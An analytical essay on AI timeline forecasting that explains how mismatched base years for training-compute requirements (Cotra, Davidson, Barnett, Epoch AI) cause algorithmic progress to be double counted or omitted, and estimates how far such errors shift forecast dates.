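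In a discussion of the article, one reader compared Barnett's 1e32 with the median requirement of 1e31 from an aggressive setting of Davidson's interactive model, and treated the two as 1 OOM apart. But Barnett's figure was in 2023 FLOP and the model's was in 2022 FLOP. Barnett pointed this out in his reply and later clarified that one 2023 FLOP is worth about two 2022 FLOP.

Barnett's 1e32 therefore becomes 2e32 in 2022 terms, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 20 instead of 10. Converting in the wrong direction would give 5e31, which is too low by a factor of 4.

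After conversion, Barnett's estimate happens to equal the 2e32 in the 2025 update, but the two figures are for different systems. Barnett's definition of transformative AI can be met by a 30% rise in world output above its previous peak, while the update's figure is for AI that can automate all economic tasks. Barnett considered his definition easier to meet, and noted that Davidson's model allows an order of magnitude for the difference. To compare the two models, he entered 1e33 rather than 1e32 into Davidson's. The change of year explains a factor of 2 in that tenfold increase, and the stricter definition could explain the rest.

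The factor of 2 for one year also implies that algorithms improve 2x a year, but Davidson's model assumed about 1.3x. The reader noticed this and suggested raising the model's returns to software research from 1.25 to about 3.5 to match. Without that change, the forecast would adjust Barnett's requirement at 2x a year and then project further progress at about 1.3x.

Another reader mixed up physical and effective compute. The reader started with 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2022, projected growth of 4.2x a year to a physical run of 2.6e28 FLOP in 2027, and then factored in algorithmic improvements to reach 1e29 or 1e30. Barnett answered that he had been discussing physical FLOP there, and that his 1e32 requirement was a separate figure tied to 2023 algorithms. The reader's larger numbers are comparable to that requirement only if they include the four years of algorithmic progress from 2023 to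 2027. A multiplier starting at GPT-4's assumed date of 2022 would count an extra year.

Barnett drew his final probability distribution by judgement, allowing for regulation and other delays, so there is no multiplier to check. The base year he gives for his 1e32 figure still matters to anyone who reuses it. If someone enters it unconverted in Davidson's interactive model, which starts in 2022, the forecast counts a year of algorithmic progress twice.

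### Forecasts from measured abilities

Some newer forecasts start from what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

That trend already includes algorithmic progress, because each new model in the data used the algorithms of its time as well as more compute. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend and then speeds it up because algorithms also improve 3x a year counts the same progress twice, even though the forecast has no training requirement or base year.

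Whitfill and colleagues separate the two contributions by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms, so differences within a family should come mostly from compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated time horizons for these models, partly from their scores on other benchmarks, and found that the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. Ten times the compute makes it about 2.8 times longer.

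Whitfill and colleagues also adjusted for how developers had divided their compute between model size and training data. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. The adjustment used the Chinchilla formula to find the least compute that would reach each model's loss, much like the earlier calculation for Gopher. The adjusted figures fit a single slope better than the raw ones, with an R² of 0.949 instead of 0.906.

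Algorithmic progress is then what remains after subtracting the effect of compute:

growth of algorithms = (growth of horizon / 0.454) − growth of compute,

with all three growth rates in logarithms. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year. With an exponent of 0.454, this takes about 14x a year of effective compute. Physical compute grew roughly 4x a year, which leaves about 3.5x for algorithms.

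Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x. It is wide partly because the exponent comes from only two model families. They warn that the exponent may not apply to other models. Their method has the advantage of including post-training.

Their forecast doesn't actually need this separate rate. Because they assume that algorithmic progress slows down when compute for experiments does, they scale the whole trend:

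future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, so does the horizon's. The horizon's past growth already includes past algorithmic progress, and the formula does not add it again. The assumption about experiments may be wrong, and it rules out AI speeding up research without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers in the calculation, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

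A forecaster could use the fitted line to estimate a training requirement. Suppose the best system of 2025 had a time horizon of one hour and a transformative system needed a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 167^(1/0.454), or about 79,000. Multiplying the 2025 system's physical compute by that factor gives the compute required with 2025 algorithms, so the multiplier for algorithmic progress has to start in 2025. The exponent was fitted to data from models released in 2024, but those data determine only the slope of the line and don't change the base year.

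Models that also simulate AI speeding up its own development need more care, because faster research should speed up only the part of the trend that comes from algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, puts a lot of weight on AI-driven research speedups. Its median date for full coding automation moved by three to five years from the version published that April, mainly because it modelled automated research better.

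If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, then with the figures above, algorithms would improve about 12x a year instead of 3.5x. With physical compute still growing 4x a year, effective compute would grow about 49x. A forecaster who multiplied the existing 14x trend by the full 12x would get about 170x, counting the ordinary 3.5x twice. This error would compound every year, so it would quickly exceed the error from a one-time mismatch of base years.

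## Combining requirement estimates from different years

A forecaster with several estimates of the training requirement may want to combine them. Averaging their logarithms gives a single requirement. Mixing their probability distributions gives a range of possible requirements with a probability for each. If the estimates haven't been adjusted to the same base year, both methods give biased results, but in different ways.

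Three figures from the forecasts already described can serve as an example: Cotra's 3e34 FLOP for the medium-horizon anchor (2020 algorithms), Davidson's 1e36 (2022, according to the interactive version of his model) and Barnett's 1e32 (2023). Cotra's figure is for a model that transforms the economy, Davidson's is for AI that can do all cognitive work, and Barnett's is for AI that could raise world output by 30%. Because these milestones differ, the average of the three figures is not the requirement for any particular system, and the example only shows the arithmetic.

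### Averaging the logarithms

An ordinary average of the three figures is 3.4e35, which is almost exactly a third of Davidson's. Barnett's estimate could fall from 1e32 to 1e28 without visibly changing it. Averaging logarithms avoids this, because a factor of ten then counts the same at any scale. With weights w that add up to 1, the pooled requirement is

log10 R = w₁ log10 R₁ + w₂ log10 R₂ + w₃ log10 R₃.

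With equal weights this is (34.48 + 36 + 32) / 3 = 34.16, or 1.4e34 FLOP.

That figure mixes three different units. If algorithms improve 3x a year, Davidson's requirement is 9 times higher in terms of 2020 algorithms, and Barnett's is 27 times higher. The three estimates then become 3e34, 9e36 and 2.7e33, and their log average is 9e34.

The bias in the raw average is the weighted mean of the offsets, where each offset is the progress between 2020 and that estimate's base year. The offsets are 0, 0.95 and 1.43 OOM, and their mean is 0.80 OOM, a factor of 6.2. Comparing the raw average with a multiplier that starts in 2020 would count this factor twice. The factor is smaller than the 27 for Barnett's estimate alone because Barnett's has only a third of the weight and Cotra's has no offset.

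If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the raw average's base year is the weighted mean of the three estimates' years, which falls two-thirds of the way through 2021. A forecaster could keep 1.4e34 and get a correct result by starting the algorithmic progress multiplier at that point. Starting it in 2023, the year of the newest estimate, would leave out a factor of 4.3 in algorithmic progress.

### Mixing the distributions

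A log average makes sense if the estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity. If they come from competing theories, the average can be a value that neither theory supports. Cotra's short- and long-horizon anchors have medians of 1e31 and 1e38, and their log average is about 3e34. If the short-horizon theory is right, that average is about 3,000 times too high.

Cotra therefore mixed the distributions. Each anchor's weight is her probability that it describes the least computation that would be enough, and the chance that the requirement is below any level x is

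P(R < x) = w₁P₁(R < x) + w₂P₂(R < x) + …

Unlike a log average, a mixture can also include the possibility that every theory is wrong. Cotra assigns 10% to requirements above all her anchors without estimating how much compute they would involve. She drew an arbitrary curve for this possibility in her chart and explained that its position doesn't affect the calculation.

All of Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so her mixture is consistent. If a forecaster mixes estimates from different years, converting them to a reference year moves only the components dated after that year. We can illustrate the effect by giving each of the three example estimates a third of the weight and an invented standard deviation of 2 OOM.

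| | Without conversion | In 2020 terms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (FLOP) | 5.5e30 | 6.1e31 | 11x |
| Median (FLOP) | 1.6e34 | 7.8e34 | 4.7x |
| 90th percentile (FLOP) | 3.0e37 | 1.7e38 | 5.7x |
| Chance that the requirement is below 1e30 | 5.8% | 1.9% | About a third |

The low end moves most because it comes almost entirely from Barnett's estimate. Without conversion, that estimate accounts for 92% of the probability below 1e30, although it has a third of the weight. Low requirements produce early arrival dates, so the mistake roughly triples the chance of a very early arrival, while it shifts the median less than it shifts the log average.

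This pattern depends on the newest estimate also being the lowest. If Davidson's 1e36 were the only figure dated after 2020, failing to convert it would barely affect the early tail. But later estimates will often be lower, partly because they already include more algorithmic progress.

Checking only the median can therefore miss the problem. Astral Codex Ten observes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the model's estimates. That is reassuring about her median, but the probability of an early date still depends on the low anchors and on whether their base years are right.

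### Converting to one year

The correction has six steps:

1. Find the year whose algorithms each estimate assumes.
2. Choose one reference year and convert every estimate to it. Multiply an estimate from a later year by the progress since the reference year, and divide an estimate from an earlier year by the progress up to it.
3. Pool the converted estimates.
4. Start the progress multiplier in the reference year.
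5. Convert the progress ceiling to the same year.
6. Convert any evidence from past training runs to the same year, and use it only once.

With 2023 as the reference year, the example estimates become 1.1e33, 3.3e35 and 1e32. Their log average is 3.3e33, which is the earlier figure of 9e34 divided by 27. Both figures give the same forecast date if each is used with the multiplier for its own reference year.

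The year assigned to an estimate can matter as much as the rate of algorithmic progress chosen. If Davidson's 1e36 assumes 2020 algorithms, as he writes in his report, it needs no conversion to 2020, and the pooled requirement in 2020 terms is 4.3e34 instead of 9e34. The conversion should also cover only the algorithmic gains included in the estimate. If Barnett's figure included only the gain from a better split between model size and data, a factor of 2 to 4, the pooled requirement would be about 4e34 to 5e34, with Davidson's figure still dated to 2022.

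### Moving the ceiling

Progress made after a ceiling's base year reduces the improvement that remains. Cotra allows the medium-horizon anchor at most a 1,000-fold improvement (3 OOM) after 2020. If algorithms improved 27-fold by 2023, the ceiling from 2023 onward is 1,000 / 27, or about 37. A forecaster who moved the multiplier's start to 2023 but left the ceiling at 1,000 would allow a total gain of 27,000 since 2020. This mistake would not affect the forecast until the multiplier approached 37, so checking only the early years would not reveal it.

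Epoch AI's ceiling is relative to 2023 and has a median of about 5.2 OOM. Measured from 2020, the median is 6.6 OOM, assuming progress of 3x a year, so the gap between this ceiling and Cotra's 3 OOM is wider than in the published figures. Epoch AI's formula applies the ceiling to a multiplier that starts in 2022, but the one-year difference matters little because the ceiling's 80% interval is roughly 2 to 12 OOM.

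Anyone who puts a rate of 3x a year into Cotra's model should also reconsider the ceilings, since she chose them alongside much slower rates. She expected the medium-horizon requirement to halve every two years, so progress would take about 20 years to reach the 3 OOM ceiling. At 3x a year it would take 6.3 years, and progress would have stopped in the spring of 2026. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have 2 OOM ceilings, it would have stopped in early 2024.

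Each estimate in a mixture can have its own ceiling, as Cotra's anchors do, whereas a log average has to use one ceiling for all of them. This is another reason to mix distributions when the underlying theories differ.

### Evidence from past training runs

A past training run tested only the algorithms of its own time. A run of 1e23 FLOP in 2020 that did not produce transformative AI is evidence that R(2020) is above 1e23. It is evidence only that R(2023) is above 3.7e21, because 2023 algorithms could have matched that run with 27 times less compute. Cotra similarly notes that her distributions for later years may include requirements below 1e23, although she gives them no probability in 2020.

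Cotra treats requirements below 1e23 FLOP as ruled out and those above 1e27 as unaffected, with the evidence weakening steadily in between on a log scale. Newer runs are stronger evidence once converted to 2020 terms. A 2023 run of 3e25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's, converts to 8.1e26, almost at her upper limit. Updating her distribution would therefore remove much of the low-end probability that she only reduced.

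This evidence should also change the weights in a mixture. Each estimate's weight should be multiplied by the share of its probability that has not been ruled out, because an estimate that put more probability on the ruled-out requirements was a worse prediction. Cotra's adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of any other's. She took these losses into account when she chose the weights. Adjusting each distribution separately and then mixing them with the old weights would ignore these losses.

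Published distributions often already include this adjustment, and it is easy to apply it again when pooling them. Under Cotra's rule, a requirement of 1e25 keeps half its original probability (before rescaling), and applying the rule twice would leave a quarter. This would count the same evidence twice, even if all the base years matched.

Epoch AI's correction for the upper bound has a similar complication. It shrinks each requirement toward 1e25 FLOP, which is expressed in terms of the algorithms of that requirement's base year. Suppose the unadjusted requirement is 1e35 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Shrinking it gives 1.4e32, which converts to 3.8e33 in 2020 terms. Converting first and then shrinking toward 1e25 gives 1.5e33, which is too low by a factor of 2.6. The forecaster should either shrink before converting or also convert the 1e25 to 2.7e26.

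### Using one rate or two

A forecaster can convert an estimate despite uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress. If they use the same rate to convert the estimate and to project the multiplier, the rate cancels over the years between the two base years.

Let c be the rate used for converting and p the rate used for projecting, both in OOM a year. Take 2020 as the reference year and consider an estimate with a later base year b. In 2020 terms the threshold rule is

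log10 C(t) + p(t − 2020) ≥ log10 R(b) + c(b − 2020).

Subtracting p(b − 2020) from both sides gives

log10 C(t) + p(t − b) ≥ log10 R(b) + (c − p)(b − 2020).

If c equals p, the last term disappears, leaving the original estimate with a multiplier that starts in year b. Barnett's estimate on its own then gives the same date whether the forecaster assumes progress of 3x or 10x a year between 2020 and 2023, though the date still depends on the rate after 2023.

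If the rate used to convert between base years differs from the rate used to project progress, the error in OOM is the difference between the annual rates, in OOM, times the number of years between the base years. Suppose a forecaster converts Barnett's figure to 2020 terms at 3x a year but projects progress from 2020 at the 1.3x a year that Cotra expected. The rates differ by 0.36 OOM a year, so after three years the requirement is 1.1 OOM, or a factor of 12, too high, and the forecast date is too late. Swapping the rates makes the requirement too low by the same factor, because the conversion then corrects only part of the double count.

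In a log average, the overall gap is the weighted mean of the individual gaps, which is 1.67 years in the example. This gives an error of 0.6 OOM, or a factor of 4. In a mixture, the error is again largest for the estimates with the latest base years.

Using two rates of progress is fine if they apply to different years. Someone who believed that progress had sped up after 2023 to 16x a year, the low end of MIRI's range, could convert at 3x a year up to 2023 and project at 16x afterwards. The error is to start the 16x projection in 2020, which implies 4,096x of progress by 2023, when the conversion used only 27x for the same years.

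It is usually safest to convert every estimate to the latest base year in the pool. The conversions then use only past progress, and the projection starts from that year, so the past and projected rates never cover the same years.

Cancellation doesn't help with the older estimates. Cotra's 3e34 becomes 1.1e33 in 2023 terms if algorithmic progress was 3x a year, but 3e31 if it was 10x, so the forecaster needs to know which rate is closer. The pooled estimate therefore still depends on past progress, because it includes estimates made before that progress happened.

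Simulations can reintroduce the error when the rate of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's model draws a new rate for each run. If a forecaster added an estimate converted to 2022 terms at a fixed 3x a year, the conversion and the projection would use different rates in nearly every run where they overlap. The easiest fix is to convert the estimate inside each run, using that run's rate.

### Pooling arrival dates instead

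A forecaster can avoid converting requirements by pooling finished forecasts. Each model uses its own requirement and multiplier to produce a probability of arrival by each year, and the forecaster averages those probabilities. One model can count FLOP in 2020 terms and another in 2023 terms, because both produce probabilities for calendar years.

Epoch AI combined five models in a 2023 review of AI timelines. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially right. Cotra's model received an average weight of 50%, with individual weights from 14% to 83%. The review fitted a smooth curve to each model's published probabilities and took a weighted average of the curves, which gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2050 and a median of 2089. For five judgement-based forecasts, it took the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gave a median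 of 2045.

Epoch AI used different methods to combine models and judgement-based forecasts. Models start from different assumptions, so in a linear average, each weight can represent the probability that a model's assumptions hold. Judgement-based forecasts are already overall views, so the task is to combine the information behind them. According to the review, the forecasts covered somewhat different milestones, and the result for the models depended on the weights and even more on the averaging method.

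This procedure does not double count algorithmic progress. Only Cotra's model starts from a training requirement that falls as algorithms improve, and the review kept that model's requirement and multiplier together. The other models use approaches such as treating AI research as a series of trials or estimating when computers could simulate a brain.

Pooling dates does not correct an error within one of the models, though. Cotra's model gives 47% by 2050 and has half the weight, so it contributes more than four-fifths of the pooled probability by that year. If its base years had been wrong, most of that probability would have been wrong too.

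A different objection, from a reader of the version that Epoch posted on a forum, is that simulating a brain is a separate route to transformative AI, so its probability should perhaps be added to the others instead of averaged with them. An author replied that some of the other models implicitly include that route. The same question arises with training requirements, because if several methods would work, developers need only enough compute for the one that requires the least. Cotra avoids the problem by defining her weights in terms of the least computation that would be enough.

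Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2024 comparison also leaves each requirement estimate in its original model, so it doesn't count any progress twice. Qureshi separates how much compute each model requires from when developers could have it, then compares the resulting median dates: 2052 for Cotra's model and 2033 for Epoch AI's. Qureshi considers these dates fairly close, given that some experts expect to wait a century or more, but warns that agreement between forecasts may partly reflect their influence on each other. Epoch AI describes its model as most similar to Cotra's, so an average of the two dates is less informative than an average of two independent forecasts.

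Forecast dates still need labels showing which version of a model produced them. Epoch AI revised its model several times, and the model's published medians include 2029, 2033 and 2036. Someone pooling forecasts should check that they haven't included two versions of the same model.

Replacing some of a model's inputs falls between pooling requirements and pooling dates. Hadshar (2023) put forecasts from the 2022 tournament into Epoch AI's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The tournament's 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions. Hadshar replaced the rate of algorithmic progress, current spending and spending growth, but kept the model's training requirement because the tournament had not asked about it.

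| | Epoch AI's defaults at the time | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Spending growth (a year) | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The intervals aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile forecast to the median 95th.

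Changing the rate this way creates no new double count. Hadshar didn't convert the requirement between years, so there was no conversion rate for the new projection to be inconsistent with. Slower progress also reduces the effect of the possible one-year mismatch in Epoch AI's model. With the middle of the superforecasters' range and the model's usual adjustment for transformative AI, one year of progress is a factor of only about 1.25.

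The model uses a spending forecast for 2024 as its value for 2023. At the superforecasters' growth rates, this overstates physical compute by at most 11%, and Hadshar found that current spending had very little effect on the results.

With the same tournament's forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gave a median of about 2090, 25 years later than Epoch AI's. This difference doesn't measure the gap between the two requirements, because the two exercises did not replace exactly the same inputs. The tournament's question about hardware prices had no direct counterpart in Epoch AI's model. The dates also don't represent what the forecasters believed. Epoch AI's model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly.

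## How far the double count moves a forecast

If growth rates are steady, counting three years of algorithmic progress twice makes a forecast about seven months to two years too early. The shift is the time effective compute takes to grow by the double-counted factor. This table gives the shift for a requirement that already reflects 2023 algorithms and a multiplier that starts in 2020.

| Growth rates | Algorithms, per year | Physical compute, per year | Progress counted twice | Algorithms' share of growth | Date too early by |
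|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, from Astral Codex Ten | 1.3x | 2.8x | 0.34 OOM | 20% | 0.6 years |
| Cotra's, from her own inputs | 1.3x | 1.9x | 0.36 OOM | 31% | 0.9 years |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 0.56 OOM | 63% | 1.9 years |
| Worked example | 3x | 4x | 1.43 OOM | 44% | 1.3 years |
| Faster compute | 3x | 5x | 1.43 OOM | 41% | 1.2 years |
| Faster algorithms | 6x | 4x | 2.33 OOM | 56% | 1.7 years |
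| Much faster algorithms | 10x | 4x | 3.00 OOM | 62% | 1.9 years |

The row for Cotra's own inputs uses a halving time of 2.5 years for the requirement, within her range of 2 to 3.5 years. Halving times of 2 and 3.5 years would give shifts of 1.1 and 0.7 years, respectively. The 5x a year for physical compute is Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models since 2020, from a page updated in November 2026.

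If algorithms and physical compute improve at constant rates, double counting can't shift a forecast by more than the gap between the base years. With a three-year gap, algorithms alone would produce the double-counted progress again in three years, and growth in physical compute shortens that time.

This is also why the shifts in the table vary so little. Faster algorithmic progress increases the spurious factor, but it also makes effective compute grow faster. Epoch AI's survey gives an 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year for algorithmic progress. Across that interval, the spurious factor ranges from 8 to 125,000, but the shift ranges only from 1.0 to 2.2 years if physical compute grows 4x a year.

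A small double count can move a forecast as much as a large one if spending and chip performance grow slowly. The superforecasters whose answers Hadshar put into Cotra's model expected the compute needed for image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra assumed, but they expected spending to grow and chips to improve much more slowly. At their rate, double counting three years of algorithmic progress introduces a factor of only 3.7, but this still moves the forecast date by 1.9 years. That is the same shift that a factor of 1,000 causes when algorithms improve 10x a year.

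### When growth changes

The three-year limit fails if effective compute later grows more slowly than algorithms alone improved between 2020 and 2023. If algorithms improved 3x a year in that period, the limit would fail only if algorithms and physical compute together grew by less than 3x a year afterwards.

*Slowdown After 2028* describes how growth could fall that far. On the current trend, funding would have to reach $770 billion by 2030, which the post describes as unlikely unless AI first becomes much more capable. Once funding stops growing, training compute grows only as fast as computation gets cheaper, so its growth falls from 3.55x a year to 1.4x. Training systems might grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and growing that much again would take another 22 years.

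If algorithms kept improving 3x a year during such a slowdown, effective compute would grow 4.2x a year and the factor of 27 would equal 2.3 years of growth, still within the limit. But if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithms would improve only about 1.34x a year, and the same factor would equal 5.2 years of growth.

Growth is slowest at the end of Cotra's forecast. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, algorithms in her model stop improving after about 45 years and computation stops getting cheaper after about 50. From then on, effective compute grows only because spending rises with the economy, at 3% a year. At that pace, effective compute takes 28 years to grow by the 0.36 OOM from Cotra's rates.

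No date in her forecast moves by the full 28 years, because the forecast ends in 2100, only about 25 years after prices level off. The evolution anchor, for example, reaches a 50% chance around 2090. If prices abruptly stop falling in 2075, a double count of 0.36 OOM would move that date 16 years earlier, to about 2074. Fifteen of those years come from the period of 3% growth, and the rest from just before it, when chips are still getting cheaper.

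The double count can also make a forecast show a requirement being met this century when it otherwise would not be. This happens to any requirement up to 0.36 OOM above the effective compute available in 2100, a narrow band that holds little probability. About half of the evolution anchor's distribution is still out of reach in 2100. If that distribution had a standard deviation of 2 OOM (an invented figure), the double count would add about 7 percentage points to the probability that the anchor's requirement is met by 2100. The anchor has a weight of 10%, so the overall forecast would rise by less than one point. A spurious factor of 27 would add about 26 points to the anchor's probability and 2.6 to the overall forecast.

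An error this persistent also requires a limit on progress that counts from 2020. Suppose the forecaster allows at most a 1,000-fold improvement after 2023 but starts the multiplier in 2020. The multiplier reaches 1,000 three years too soon and stops there. The correct multiplier reaches 1,000 three years later, and from then on the double count has no effect. If the 1,000-fold limit instead covers all progress since 2020, the correct limit after 2023 is lower than 1,000, so the spurious factor never goes away.

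Progress might also slow without stopping, which the Alignment Newsletter's 2020 summary of Cotra's report considers more likely. A commenter on *Examining Evolution* offers compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, as a precedent. After rapid early gains, compiler improvements now take 18 to 50 years to double the speed of compiled programs. If AI algorithms improved at that pace while spending grew 3% a year, the 0.36 OOM would move the forecast by 12 to 19 years instead of 28.

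Growth could instead speed up if AI takes over much of AI research. In the central scenario of the 2025 update of Davidson's model, effective compute grows by about 10 OOM in the two years around full automation. At that rate, it grows 27-fold in three to four months, which suggests that the double count hardly matters.

That doesn't hold in Davidson's model, because the acceleration comes when AI is capable enough to do the research, not on a fixed calendar date. A forecaster who double counts progress expects AI to become that capable sooner, so the acceleration moves earlier too. The shift in the forecast therefore depends on how long the factor of 27 takes at the slower growth rates before the acceleration, which is still 1.3 years at 12x a year.

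### Comparing a new training run with an old requirement

Leaving out algorithmic progress can cause a larger error than counting it twice, because the gap between base years is often longer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e26 FLOP at the start of 2026. At 3x a year, six years of algorithmic progress is a factor of 729, so the run is equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP in 2020 terms. A forecaster who compares the raw 1e26 with one of Cotra's 2020 requirements leaves out almost 3 OOM of progress.

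The short-horizon anchor has a median of 1e31 FLOP, which is 5 OOM above the raw figure but only about 2.1 OOM above the converted one. If effective compute grows 12x a year from 2026, the correct date for reaching the anchor is around the start of 2028, but the raw comparison gives August 2030. For the medium-horizon anchor, at 3e34 FLOP, the raw comparison moves the date from early 2031 to late 2033. Both raw dates are about 2.7 years too late, which is 44% of the six-year gap.

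If the forecaster also ignores future algorithmic progress and projects only physical compute, at 4x a year, the short-horizon date moves to 2034.

This mistake is easy to make because developers and researchers report training runs in physical FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP, and it is easy to compare that number directly with Cotra's table. *Examining Evolution* similarly compares Cotra's requirements with Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model that took roughly 1e24 FLOP. This did little to weaken the post's point that most of the requirements were far out of reach, because two years of progress at 3x a year is just under 1 OOM and those requirements were at least 6 OOM away.

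By 2026, the conversion matters much more and depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At the 1.3x a year that Cotra expected, a 1e26 FLOP run counts as only 4.8e26 FLOP in 2020 terms. At 6x a year it counts as 4.7e30, about half the short-horizon median, and at 10x it counts as 1e32, ten times that median. The answer to whether developers have already tested the short-horizon anchor therefore depends on the rate assumed.

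In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers the anchor based on a horizon of seconds ruled out, because METR's measurements show AI systems completing many tasks that take people hours. His argument needs no conversion and doesn't depend on a rate of algorithmic progress, but it assumes that an anchor's horizon, which concerns feedback during training, corresponds to the length of the tasks METR measures.

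### Larger errors

Errors in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts shifted them by many more years than a three-year double count would. Cotra and Davidson underestimated algorithmic progress and did not account for training runs getting longer. Alexander's 2026 review puts the growth in effective compute they expected at 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year.

In a simple calculation, that difference makes the forecast date more than nine years earlier. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3e34, which is 11.5 OOM higher. Effective compute covers that gap in 20.6 years if it grows 3.6x a year, or 11.2 years if it grows 10.7x a year. The calculation ignores Cotra's ceilings and spending cap, but no double count in the table moves the date by nearly as much.

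Alexander's 3.6x may overstate the growth rate the two forecasters expected. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5x a year, and the 2025 update of Davidson's model gives the same figure for the original interactive version. At 2.5x a year, the 11.5 OOM would take almost 29 years, so the error in the growth rate would have an even larger effect on the forecast.

The training requirement mattered at least as much as growth in Davidson's model. The 2025 update changed the two separately and then together, with these results for the date of full economic automation:

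| | Original requirement, 1e36 FLOP | Lower requirement, 2e32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth, about 2.5x a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Updated growth, about 12x a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone moves the date by about six years and the lower requirement alone by eight, but together they move it by only about twelve, because each order of magnitude taken off the requirement saves less time when effective compute grows faster. A double count also shifts the date less when growth is faster. If the update had not converted 2024 systems to 2022 terms, the missing factor of 17 would have made its date a little over a year too early, with effective compute growing 12x a year.

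The simulation doesn't sustain 12x a year. With the updated growth rates, cutting the requirement by 3.7 OOM moves the forecast six years earlier, so effective compute must grow by only about 4x a year on average over those years. One likely reason is that Davidson's model caps training at 10% of the world's AI computation, and faster growth reaches that cap sooner. At 4x a year, a spurious factor of 27 would shift the forecast by 2.4 years, which is more than any shift in the first table but well below the effect of either correction.

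The update's growth rates alone take Davidson's model only to late 2034, and they include faster growth in physical compute as well as in algorithms. Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, but that figure is an average over scenarios that also assume a lower requirement. These results complicate his claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close.

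*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and argues that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The post also attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working out an answer. It estimates that GPT-5 took less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times more than the last. A forecast that tracks only training compute would miss the gain from test-time compute. One commenter valued that gain at about two years of progress and expected it to run out because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Even if the commenter is right, leaving it out would be a bigger mistake than most of the double counts in the table.

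Cotra's own sensitivity analysis also gave a wide range. According to the Alignment Newsletter, she considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest. Hadshar's version with superforecasters' inputs gives a 35% chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2070 and 60% by 2100, whereas Cotra's inputs give about 46% by 2050. Correcting the base year in any of these forecasts would leave most of that disagreement in place.

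An error in the growth rate matters less as effective compute approaches the threshold, but a double count shifts the forecast by the same number of years at any distance. Suppose effective compute really grows 10.7x a year, with algorithms improving 3x a year. Counting three years of algorithmic progress twice adds about 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) and makes the date 1.4 years too early. Assuming growth of 3.6x a year instead of 10.7x makes the date about 0.8 years too late for every OOM still to go. The growth-rate error is more than nine years at 11.5 OOM from the threshold, but it is smaller than the double-counting error within about 1.7 OOM. Within 1.4 OOM, the double-counted forecast gives a date that has already passed.
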